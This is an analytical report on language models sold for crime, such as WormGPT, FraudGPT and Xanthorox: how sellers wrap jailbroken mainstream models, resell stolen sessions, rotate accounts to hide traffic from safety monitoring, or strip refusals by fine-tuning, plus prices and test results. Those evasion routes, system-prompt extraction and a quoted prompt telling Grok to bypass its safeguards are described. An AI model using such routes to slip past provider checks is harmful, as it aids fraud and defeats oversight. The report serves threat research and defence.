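# Language models sold for crime, and which safeguards can reach them

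## What a criminal language model is and where safeguards act

A criminal language model is a chatbot or language model marketed for crime or abuse, whatever technology is behind it. Sellers have offered such products since 2023 on hacking forums, darknet markets and the messaging service Telegram, under names such as WormGPT (the first to become widely known), FraudGPT and Xanthorox. They promise fraudulent emails, malicious code or fake web pages, often for a monthly fee. The main attraction they advertise is that the products don't refuse requests.

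*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the trade, describes its usual sequence. A seller takes an existing model, puts a website or chat window in front of it, advertises on underground forums, collects payment and lets the customer enter prompts. The model that produces the answers is the product's backend, and buyers often have only the seller's claim about which model it is.

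For that reason, the definition depends on what the seller promises. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, prefers a technical definition: models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes". That is hard to apply to WormGPT 4, a later product under the old brand, because its developers will neither confirm nor deny that they trained or altered a model. It is even harder to apply to Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised their own private, self-hosted AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the product ran on several commercial models, including Google's Gemini.

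An uncensored model, one altered or trained so that it seldom refuses, is not by itself a criminal language model. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* treats the two separately, and they only partly overlap. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications built around uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could be used for lawful or harmful purposes.

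Ordinary misuse of a mainstream chatbot also differs in that the user hides a harmful purpose from a company that does not want the business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted the operations of spies, extortionists and people running fake dating apps who had used its model, Claude. The seller and buyer of a criminal language model have no such conflict of interest. The seller promises a model that will help cause harm, so a refusal is a defect in the product, and neither side has a reason to keep any safeguard working. Sellers do sometimes screen customers, but to protect themselves. When Lin and colleagues asked the vendor of DarkBERT what it could do, the vendor got scared and declined the sale.

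### What makes a model refuse

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text the model produces from a given input. A developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) observes that most underground offerings appear to be built on models that somebody else made, which this cost helps to explain.

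Adapting a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, which shifts its weights towards whatever those examples have in common. Developers use it, together with human ratings of the model's answers, to make a model refuse requests for malware or scam scripts. The same weights store this refusal behaviour and the model's other knowledge, so every copy of the weights includes both. Anyone who has the weights can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model again on examples of compliance.

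It therefore matters who holds the weights. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send text in and get text back. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many of them fit on a home computer, helped by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

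A company that runs the model on its own servers has a second layer of control, called provider-side safeguards. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of an ordinary request. The user signs in and receives a token, a string of characters that stands for the login. The user's program attaches the token to every message. The company's servers check the token, find the matching account, and look up its permissions and remaining quota before passing the text to the model. The company can also filter the incoming text and the outgoing answer, keep logs, demand proof of identity and close the account. These controls are not in the model's weights, so they don't apply when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves.

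Both layers sometimes fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers keep finding new ones for leading models. Developers usually respond by stacking safeguards, so that someone who defeats the refusals still has to get past the filters and avoid detection in the logs.

### One fraudulent email, four routes

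Suppose a fraudster asks a language model for an email to a company's accounts clerk, in the name of a regular supplier, with new bank details for the next invoice. A well-trained model will probably refuse if he explains his plan. If he doesn't, any safeguard will have trouble recognizing the fraud from the text, because honest suppliers write much the same email when they change banks. A pattern of requests, such as forty of these emails in the names of forty suppliers in one evening, is more likely to give him away, but only somebody who can see the pattern can act on it.

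The buyer of a criminal language model may have bought a wrapper, a product that passes customers' requests to another company's model, usually with a jailbreak added. The seller's server sends each request to a frontier lab under the seller's account. The lab's model can still refuse, and its filters can still block the text. The lab's logs also hold the request, but under the seller's account and mixed with those of other customers. Once the lab notices the seller, it can cut off all the customers at once by closing the seller's accounts. Google disabled every account and project it had linked to one such product, Xanthorox, although a ban like this lasts only until the seller finds another way to get access.

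An intermediary platform could sometimes act as well. Lin and colleagues found sellers displaying a free sample of their product on Poe, a Quora-owned site that hosts other people's chatbots. This broke Poe's rules, but nobody intervened while the researchers were watching, from July 2023 to March 2024.

Other sellers provide access to the mainstream service itself. Some of this access comes from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* explains that a buyer who replays a stolen session token skips the login page, the password and the second factor. Okta, which sells identity software, examined one batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens. Resellers also use promotions.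 The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes advertisements for a service called Poison Claude that attributed its low prices to the free credit Amazon's cloud business gives to new accounts.

Much of this resale is a grey market in cheap access, and a resold model counts as a criminal language model only when it is marketed for crime. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that Chinese-language relay services, which pass customers' requests on to mainstream models, appear to outnumber the English-language criminal offers and operate at a much larger scale.

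A fraudster who buys resold access gets the mainstream model with its refusals intact, so he has to supply his own jailbreak. The lab can still filter, log and block his requests. If the session is stolen, however, the logs point to the owner of the infected computer, whose quota the intruder is using up. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) relays the company's warning about such theft. Relay software makes misuse harder still to detect by spreading requests over a pool of accounts, so that forty letters may look like one letter each from forty light users. Google cautioned in May 2026 that such tools could hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. The tools are easy to obtain. Hou and colleagues, who studied unpaid use rather than crime, examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free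 chatbot access and found account selection or rotation on 19% of the 1,588 paths they traced.

Labs have begun to check identities. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government document and a live selfie, which should slow down people who open accounts in bulk but does nothing about an account whose rightful owner has already passed the check. Google suggests that providers look for network traces of the relay services themselves, which seems better suited to pooled accounts. Detection can still be slow. In one of Anthropic's cases, intruders stole a victim's AI access key and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. The reseller can also read the requests. Poison Claude's operator sees every prompt his customers send, and investigators might one day seize that record.

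When a criminal uses a self-hosted uncensored model, no frontier lab can log the requests, notice a pattern across them or close an account. The seller or the buyer downloads an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed, and runs it on a machine he chooses, without the lab's filters. If the seller runs the model, he could keep logs, and the firm that rents him the server could shut it off if it knew what was running there. If the buyer runs it at home, neither the seller nor a server firm can intervene, and the first outsider with a chance to stop an email fraud is the recipient, the recipient's mail filter or the bank.

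Deleting the original file from a public site does not undo this. 10a Labs found that other people have usually copied and repackaged it elsewhere. Buyers may not need a seller either. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports detailed instructions, with scripts, for building substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

Some arrangements fall in between. Venice.ai, a commercial service, rents out uncensored models from its own servers. 10a Labs counted 77 GitHub projects that use either the service or a model it commissioned, and at least one of them is a WormGPT clone. Such a company could in principle log requests and ban customers, even though its model seldom refuses. At the other extreme, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes criminals systematically developing their own models in the first half of 2026. The same statement also covers elaborate bypasses of mainstream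 models, so it doesn't show how many home-made models there are. That number matters little for safeguards, because a lab has no more control over a model that criminals trained themselves than over one they downloaded.

Finally, there may be no model. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a product called BLACKHATGPT through websites that promised to email access automatically once the cryptocurrency arrived, but they received nothing. Other customers made the same complaint about WormGPT on underground forums. A fraudster who buys such a product never gets to make a request, and is the only person who loses money.

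| What the buyer gets | Refusal training | Lab's filters and logs | Account ban by the lab | Others who could log or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Present; the seller's jailbreak works against it | Reach the request, under the seller's account | Cuts off all the seller's customers until he finds new access | The seller; a site that hosts the product |
| Stolen or resold mainstream access | Present; the buyer needs a jailbreak | Reach the request, under a victim's or a pooled account | Cuts off one account, perhaps an innocent person's | The reseller or relay operator |
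| Self-hosted uncensored model | Removed, or never added | Do not reach it | No account to ban | The seller, if he runs it; the firm that rents out the server |
| Nothing | No model | No request | No account to ban | Nobody; there is nothing to block |

Frontier labs therefore have a chance to act against wrappers and stolen or resold access, but not against self-hosted models. Sellers can also switch from one type of service to another. Rapid7 observes that some of the more expensive services claim to host their own models to depend less on mainstream platforms. If that is true, stricter safeguards will push part of the trade to where the labs cannot see it. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that offenders move to another tool or seller when one closes. How much displacement to expect depends on what sellers use now and how well the uncensored alternatives work.

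### What each kind of evidence can answer

Advertisements cannot settle either point. They are good evidence of what sellers think customers will pay for, but not of what the product does. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists AI tools from criminal marketplaces with the warning that its researchers have not validated the claimed capabilities. To find out what is behind a product, someone has to obtain it and inspect its code or traffic, and the findings apply only to sellers who deliver a product and only at the time of the test. Counts of uncensored models measure supply but don't show who uses the models. Forum posts show what offenders think of these tools, or at least what they are willing to say where rivals and police can read it.

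Case records from companies and investigators come closest to measuring actual harm, but, as the table suggests, they cover models hosted by companies better than models people run themselves. Anthropic can report on how people used Claude, but it has no logs from a model running on someone's own computer. Flashpoint similarly reports that much of the activity now takes place in closed environments that defenders cannot observe. Experiments avoid part of this problem by measuring, under controlled conditions, how much a model helps a person with a given task. Calculations can estimate how much hardware a seller needs, even if nobody has seen the machine.

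## What sellers advertise, and at what price

On 28 June 2023, a user of Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, advertised a chatbot called WormGPT as the biggest enemy of ChatGPT. According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a history of the name by a company that monitors criminal forums, the seller claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a free open-weight model from 2021. He said he trained it on malware code, write-ups of software exploits and templates for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). When a prospective buyer asked in July which model he used and what data he had trained it on, he named GPT-J and said users found it better at correcting errors than GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

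Trustwave, a security company that collected the advertisements that summer, found the chatbot advertised for €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. On 14 July the seller also posted on Exploit, a mostly Russian-speaking forum, offering a second version for €550 a year and a private build for €5,000. He illustrated his posts with pictures of the chatbot writing malicious code. Trustwave had no access to the product and no proof that the pictures were genuine.

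FraudGPT appeared in the same month. By 22 July, its seller was promoting it on several dark web boards and Telegram channels as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. He claimed thousands of sales and posted a video of the product writing a fake bank page and fraudulent text messages. He charged between $90 and $200 a month depending on the board, although he used the same nickname everywhere. Trustwave could not explain the difference. The boards might charge sellers different fees, the seller might be greedy, or someone might be imitating him.

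### A name that anyone can use

The original WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, after heavy press coverage. The next day another seller advertised Evil-GPT on the same forums for $10, calling it the best alternative. EscapeGPT, WolfGPT and others followed before the end of the year. In 2024 listings for a "WormGPT 3.0" appeared in forum sections for unverified sellers, and SOCRadar found their pitch nearly identical to the one from 2023. Two BreachForums users offered their own products under the WormGPT name, one in October 2024 and one in February 2025. Two sites on the ordinary web also took subscriptions for WormGPT, but SOCRadar found no verifiable link between either site and the original developer.

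WormGPT 4 appeared on underground forums in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. HEAL Security lists WormGPT 4's prices as $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access.

Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, call WormGPT "a brand hijacked by opportunists" in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. They found several Telegram channels using the name, as well as chatbots on FlowGPT, a public site for sharing them. They think it very unlikely that any of these services descends from the original. One group with a similar name was looking for investors and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 of them, a figure the researchers doubt. The seller of Xanthorox reportedly began in a failed partnership with another group that used the WormGPT name.

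CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that the security company Halcyon similarly found that WormGPT leads the market for criminal language models only as a brand with several operators, some of whom take the money and deliver nothing. A price, test result or customer count for "WormGPT" therefore applies to one seller at one time, and figures for different sellers cannot be combined into the history of a single product.

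### The surveys of 2026

Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), also reported the sharpest rise in advertisements. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, covers the talk where Cynthia Kaiser, Halcyon's head of ransomware research, presented the results. Her team analysed about 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five specialised markets. Posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, 39 times as many.

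Kaiser divided the goods into four groups. The first is criminal language models such as WormGPT. The second is deepfakes, synthetic voices and faces that buyers use to impersonate people or defeat identity checks. The third is AI additions to malware and criminal infrastructure, including an automated call centre that speaks 25 languages and plays background office noise to reassure victims. The fourth, jailbroken and stolen access to mainstream services, is the cheapest and accounts for most of the offers.

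The 1,486 posts also cover deepfakes and stolen accounts, so they are not a count of criminal language models. The number of posts could rise because more people are reselling stolen accounts, even if the number of criminal chatbots stays the same. ReliaQuest, another security company, also saw forum users move from branded products such as Evil-GPT and FraudGPT to jailbreaks, resold accounts and uncensored open-weight models. This shift may also explain why Ciancaglini and Sancho, looking back on 2025, no longer saw new brands every week and thought the market was settling around a few established sellers.

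Trellix, also a security company, described a handful of offers in detail instead of counting posts. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and includes three products that fit the definition of a criminal language model:

- **MessiahGPT**, advertised on BreachForums, comes with 50 free queries and no registration. Its seller claims to have trained it from scratch on dark web archives and leaked documents, without any of the training that teaches a model to refuse.
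- **APEX AI** is a planning tool for break-ins. The customer enters the internet domain of a target and supposedly receives a ranked plan of attack, with the exact commands, that ends in ransomware. The seller first offered it as software for the buyer's own machine.
- **DarkGPT** is a Telegram bot for Russian speakers, with three free queries before payment.

Trellix could not verify the technical claims for any of these products, including whether DarkGPT is an altered model on the seller's own computer or a wrapper. In a later advertisement for a web version of APEX AI, apparently from the same source, the seller was modest about the product, calling it regular artificial intelligence with "no magic" and warning off customers who expected a finished virus from a single prompt.

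Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud saw MessiahGPT advertised on an English-language forum in July 2026, and that they cited hackers who had used it.

Rapid7 groups the products by how sellers distribute them and what buyers want from them, and treats the best-known names as examples of wider families:

| Family, by its best-known name | What the seller offers |
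|---|---|
| FraudGPT | One assistant for a whole fraud, from fake pages to scam scripts |
| GhostGPT | An uncensored chatbot inside Telegram, with little effort to get started |
| WormGPT | A famous name, now on many unrelated products |
| KawaiiGPT | Free or nearly free access for beginners |
| BruteForceAI | Automated attacks on login pages, with fewer and better-aimed attempts |
| Xanthorox | A platform of several parts, including help with coding |

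Rapid7 sees the market splitting into cheap chatbots that help inexperienced offenders produce large amounts of phishing and scam material, and more specialised tools that carry out parts of an attack on fewer, better-chosen targets. This division is more useful for choosing safeguards than a list of brands, since Rapid7 considers most of the smaller names disposable labels that sellers drop after a failure or a takedown. New names keep appearing, including Luciferus, which its seller offers by subscription (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*).

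Little of this selling is hidden. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that the developer of Xanthorox had a GitHub page, a YouTube channel with recordings of the product, a Gmail address and a Discord server where customers could pay in cryptocurrency.

### What the products cost

Most criminal chatbots cost about as much as ordinary software subscriptions. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a survey by the cybercrime investigation company Group-IB, puts the usual range at $30 to $200 a month. *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (December 2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, gives $20 to $50 as the usual price of a subscription. According to its headline, beginners are buying ordinary models disguised as hacking software.

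| Offer | Date of the offer or report | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June–July 2023 | €60–100 a month; €5,000 for a private build | Trustwave |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | $90–200 a month; $800–1,700 a year | Trustwave |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | $10 | SOCRadar |
| WormGPT 4 | From September 2025 | $50 a month; $220 for life | HEAL Security |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
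| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | From $8 a month | Trellix |
| APEX AI, web version | First half of 2026 | $100 a month | Trellix |
| Stolen ChatGPT account | June 2026 | From 10 cents | Muncaster |

Rapid7 warns that such prices are only indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. They also leave out many free tools, such as KawaiiGPT. *The proliferation and evolution of AI-powered hacking tools*, by the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists free trials, several subscription levels, support over Telegram and a seven-day money-back guarantee among the usual terms.

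Stolen access also has a wholesale market. Trellix found a bot on Exploit that buys stolen Claude sessions in any quantity, for between 50 cents and $35 each, depending on the victim's subscription and remaining quota. Such an offer is better evidence of demand than a seller's advertisement, because the buyer is offering to spend money. A relay service called CheapAI advertised access to mainstream models at 65% below the official price and promised not to add any filters of its own.

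Sellers also offer discounts for paying in advance. In 2023 a year of FraudGPT cost as much as eight or nine monthly payments, while lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs less than five monthly payments. The seller of WormGPT 4 may be competing harder for customers, or may not expect the service to last and want to collect the money early.

MessiahGPT's price of $8 a month makes it hard to believe that its seller trained the model from scratch. Suppose the training had cost $1 million, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs. The seller would need 125,000 monthly payments to recover that money. Group-IB knew of at least three active vendors of self-hosted criminal chatbots and thought they probably had more than 1,000 users in total. A seller who altered a free model, or who passes requests to someone else's model, doesn't have to recover the cost of training and can make a profit at $8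 a month.

### Products for abusing people

Hacking and fraud dominate the advertisements, but some sellers also cater to customers who want to hurt a particular person or group. MessiahGPT's seller lists planning physical attacks and making chemicals and explosives alongside ransomware and phishing. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes an uncensored dark web tool, identified in 2025, that serves extremism as well as cybercrime.

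Most products sold for sexual abuse work on images. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe "nudifying" apps and Telegram bots that turn an ordinary social media photograph into a fake nude, free or for very little money. Offenders use the results for sextortion, threatening to publish the picture unless the victim pays. The researchers say the same technology has led to a significant increase in computer-generated sexual images of children, which investigators now have to separate from pictures of real children who need rescue. The apps are not language models, but they matter here because the seller and the buyer both want the harm, as they do with a criminal chatbot.

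There is less evidence on harassment. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises a study of 97,895 underground forum threads. The researchers, from three British universities, found AI-made nudes being sold cheaply and social media bots being used for fraud and harassment. None of the surveys from 2026 describes a chatbot marketed mainly for harassing people.

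These uses change which safeguards can help. A bank can still stop a payment after a fraudulent email arrives, but it can't help once a classmate has shared a fake nude, which harms the victim without having to deceive them.

### A leaked list of customers

Possible evidence about buyers appeared in February 2026, when a BreachForums user offered for download what he said was the user database of one of the two WormGPT websites, with records of more than 19,000 people. SOCRadar dates the post to 10 February. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* says the leak exposed email addresses, payment information and subscription records.

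AhnLab treats the leak as established, but the early reports were more cautious. SOCRadar's *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected* called it alleged. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that the news site Cybernews examined a sample, which included plan types, currencies and amounts paid, and found it consistent with real user records. WormGPT's operators had not confirmed the leak.

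Botcrawl's *WormGPT Data Breach Claim Exposes 19,000 Users in Leaked Database Post* explains why a convincing sample is not enough to authenticate the leak. A thief could mix a few real records with data from older leaks and label the result with a famous name. The records could also be real but come from a reseller or a payment service. Consistent user numbers, plan prices and dates across the whole file would be harder to fake. The leak is probably at least partly genuine, but nobody has publicly authenticated the full database.

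Even if the file is genuine, it does not show that 19,000 people bought a criminal language model. It concerns one website with no known connection to the original WormGPT, and some user records may belong to people who registered but never paid. The payment fields could show how many users paid, but AhnLab, SOCRadar and Zimmermann report only the total. Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* (2026), a blog post from an IT company, nevertheless describes all 19,000 users as subscribers.

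The number suggests that interest extends well beyond the customers Group-IB knew about, but interested people may not buy. The original WormGPT's Telegram channel gained more than 5,000 subscribers within a week of its launch (Dissent, 2023, *WormGPT*), and anyone could join without buying anything.

### What the counts can support

Halcyon's increase of 3,810% is so high in large part because the team found only 38 posts in December. If it had found 380, the same 1,448 additional posts would have been a rise of 381%. Two months is also a short period, and one busy reseller with an automated account could have produced much of the increase.

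Group-IB's longer series counts new dark web threads with AI-related words in their titles, and it reports an increase of 371% between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the count rose from 4,592 in 2022 to 24,084 in 2023. It then levelled off, with 26,134 threads in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025, though the last figure may be incomplete because some of Group-IB's other counts stop in September 2025. The series ends just before Halcyon's surge begins. Two monthly figures from one company are weak evidence of a new boom in early 2026, although a boom is possible.

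The totals also differ. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits mentioned in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026. That is about 3.7 million a month, some 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February. The companies are evidently counting different things in different places, and neither total shows how many products are for sale.

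Repeated posts inflate all of these counts. Kaiser explained that sellers run a website, a Telegram bot, a channel and a forum thread at the same time, as backups for one another. One product can therefore appear in many posts. Flashpoint also describes dense spamming on Telegram and similar platforms. Reposting a message on Telegram costs almost nothing, so constant advertising is weak evidence for Trellix's view that DarkGPT earns enough to pay for its ads.

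People who report the numbers copy each other too. In Thrive's post, the writer says he personally counted 38 posts about AI hacking tools in December 2025 and nearly 1,500 in February 2026. Those are Halcyon's figures, and two independent counts are unlikely to match so closely, so the post probably doesn't confirm them.

Nearly all the firms that publish these counts sell protection against the threat they measure. Trellix, for instance, ends its survey by recommending one of its own products. This gives the firms a reason to lead with the largest percentage, although it doesn't make their underlying observations false. Rapid7 has the same commercial interest and still calls the market volatile, uneven and full of hype. Ciancaglini and Sancho, whose employer also sells security software, concluded that sellers' branding often overstates what the product can do.

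An advertisement does not prove that a working product exists or that anyone has bought it. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and never received it. SOCRadar paid in cryptocurrency on a site that used the same name, and it had access through a Telegram bot within an hour. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the name whether a product will arrive.

The criminologist Benoît Dupont suggests a better measure in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Researchers could track the share of malicious products on forums, markets and Telegram channels that sellers claim use AI. That share would not rise merely because the market grew or a company began to monitor more channels, but it would still depend on what sellers choose to call their goods. DevilGPT, for example, is named like a criminal chatbot, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it is mainly a collection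 of other people's AI tools.

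## What the products turn out to be when tested

Tests mostly support Rapid7's observation that criminal language models run on models somebody else made. Lin and colleagues, who ran the largest and oldest set of tests, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services in 25 of the listings and obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying.

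They also gathered 198 free chatbots, which they call projects, from the public hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT. A project qualified if at least one of three replies to a test request contained malicious code that compiled, a readable phishing email or a scam page that worked in a browser. The study's headline total of 212 includes both the services and the projects, so free chatbots make up 93% of it.

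The 14 services give a better picture of what a buyer would have got in 2023. Six were wrappers around models hosted by OpenAI, and one ran on an uncensored open-weight model. CodeGPT and MakerGPT consisted of jailbreaks. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received them, and they never obtained DarkBERT or DarkBARD. About two in five services were therefore wrappers and one in five was apparently fake, but the sample is small, and the sellers who took the money may still have had a product.

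### How the researchers identified the backends

The underlying model was easy to identify for some products. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so Lin and colleagues could read which model each program called. XXXGPT had a page on Poe that named its model. For products with their own websites, the researchers watched the traffic between the browser and the seller's server. EscapeGPT's requests contained a label for GPT-3.5, but the label only shows what the browser sent to the seller, who could have passed the request to any model.

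To check the uncertain cases, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which of six candidate models had produced an answer. They collected 15,114 answers by putting 20 malicious requests to the models repeatedly. The classifier's precision and recall were both 0.87 on answers not used in training. It attributed EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003 and FreedomGPT to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2, which agreed with the labels and the sellers' statements. However, the classifier always picks one of the six candidates, so it would have misidentified any product that used another model.

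Eight backends appeared across the services and projects: four models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two open-weight models. Of the 198 projects, 174 used GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues class two of the OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as uncensored because they would produce almost anything without a jailbreak. They found no public copy of either model's weights, so sellers depended on OpenAI to keep running the models. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, which cut off the sellers without OpenAI having to find them.

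The researchers also recovered 182 jailbreaks. Most were visible on the projects' pages or in the services' code, and the researchers extracted another 52 by getting chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions. The recovered jailbreaks resembled ones already circulating in public, which could produce very similar output. Customers of a wrapper were therefore paying largely to avoid having to find a jailbreak themselves.

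### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements and gave each one to every product three times. They checked whether code compiled and got past VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners. They measured how readable the emails were and ran them through a commercial spam filter. The table shows the share of all answers that passed every check, for the seven services with a known backend.

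| Service | Backend | Advertised price | Code that passed | Emails that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 19% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 67% |
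| FreedomGPT | Uncensored Llama 2 | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% |

Price didn't predict quality, and the backend didn't reliably predict it either, since three products running on GPT-3.5 scored 67%, 19% and 5% on code. BadGPT and XXXGPT usually returned no code, so the difference probably comes from how well each seller's jailbreak worked.

The free projects also refused often, although their makers had built them to comply. When asked for a phishing page, 55% of the answers on Poe and 48% on FlowGPT were refusals on ethical grounds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal training still stopped about half of these requests after somebody had tried to disable it.

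The products could write a textbook attack but could not adapt it to a particular real system, so passing the checks did not make them dangerous. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the code samples that had passed and found that 26 were malicious. But when the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system, none of the 22 that compiled worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it. The products did better against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training program, where seven of 39 attempts succeeded.

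The products' phishing emails were also less convincing than older ones. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults legitimate emails, phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 and phishing emails from the criminal products. Participants recognised 78% of the products' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. For web pages, the figures were 73% and 58%. The products' emails mostly made urgent demands for account details or money, which made people suspicious. Participants saw no sender addresses or web addresses, which often give away real phishing attempts, so the comparison covers only wording and design.

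These scores are for models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what a buyer gets now. The finding that wrappers on the same backend differ so much is more likely to hold, because the differences depend on each seller's jailbreak.

### Payments and crimes

Lin and colleagues also estimated what WormGPT earned. They found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that the seller used only for this product, and counted 84 payments to them totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The seller may have earned more through other addresses.

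The total measures what people paid, and some of them may have received nothing. The seller announced WormGPT's closure on 8 August, but payments continued for another five weeks, and the shop was still online in June 2024. Lin and colleagues report that the payments matched the advertised prices, yet the 57 Ethereum payments averaged only $27, less than half the price of the cheapest monthly subscription. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000, so a few expensive sales may account for much of the income.

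The projects on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site, but nobody knows how many of those uses were criminal and how many were out of curiosity. The researchers told Poe and FlowGPT about the projects in autumn 2023. In March 2024, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

Testing can show which backend a product uses, how often it refuses and how good its output is, but not whether a customer used that output in a crime. Lin and colleagues looked for evidence of such use by checking whether their own test output matched real-world material. None of the malicious code they had generated appeared in VirusTotal's records, and none of their phishing material was similar enough to 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages to count as a match.

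This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the products. The code search relied on hashes, digital fingerprints that change completely if one character of a file changes. Language models rarely write the same program twice, so another customer making the same request would probably have received a file with a different hash. The set of 71 emails was also tiny.

### Later tests of WormGPT's successors and Xanthorox

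The two products that BreachForums users advertised as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025 ran on different models. Simonovich, working for the security company Cato Networks, gained access to both (*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, 2025). Both were Telegram bots, and both wrote a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer. He then jailbroke the bots to extract their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation.

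The February bot mentioned Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its system prompt instructed Grok to bypass its own safeguards. A few days later, Simonovich extracted a new version of the prompt, in which the seller had added instructions not to reveal it. The October bot's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That bot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design, so Simonovich attributed it to Mixtral with high confidence. He thought the seller had probably also fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but this is much harder to establish from a conversation.

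xAI could in theory recognise such a system prompt and revoke the seller's access, Simonovich told The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, although he expected the seller to adapt. Mistral has no such option when a seller runs Mixtral himself.

A chatbot's answers about its own backend are not conclusive, because a seller can instruct it to give a false name and models sometimes get their own names wrong. The evidence about Xanthorox, a supposedly self-hosted product, is stronger. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, reports Trend Micro's test of it. The chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Gemini Pro, which only Google hosts. Its system prompt also contained a jailbreak, which a seller who controlled his own model would hardly have needed, because he could have removed its refusals. Trend Micro sent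 its findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models.

The product wrote readable, well-commented programs that did what the testers had asked, including a tool for disguising malicious scripts. It was much less useful for planning an attack, because it had no access to the internet or the dark web and no information about fairly recent software flaws. The seller also threatened to close the account of anyone who used it to make phishing pages.

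Sancho and colleagues suggest that Xanthorox's dependence on Google may explain some of these limits. A seller who lets customers browse malicious sites through a Google model risks attracting Google's attention. If this explanation is right, Google's safeguards limited Xanthorox even before Google closed the accounts behind it.

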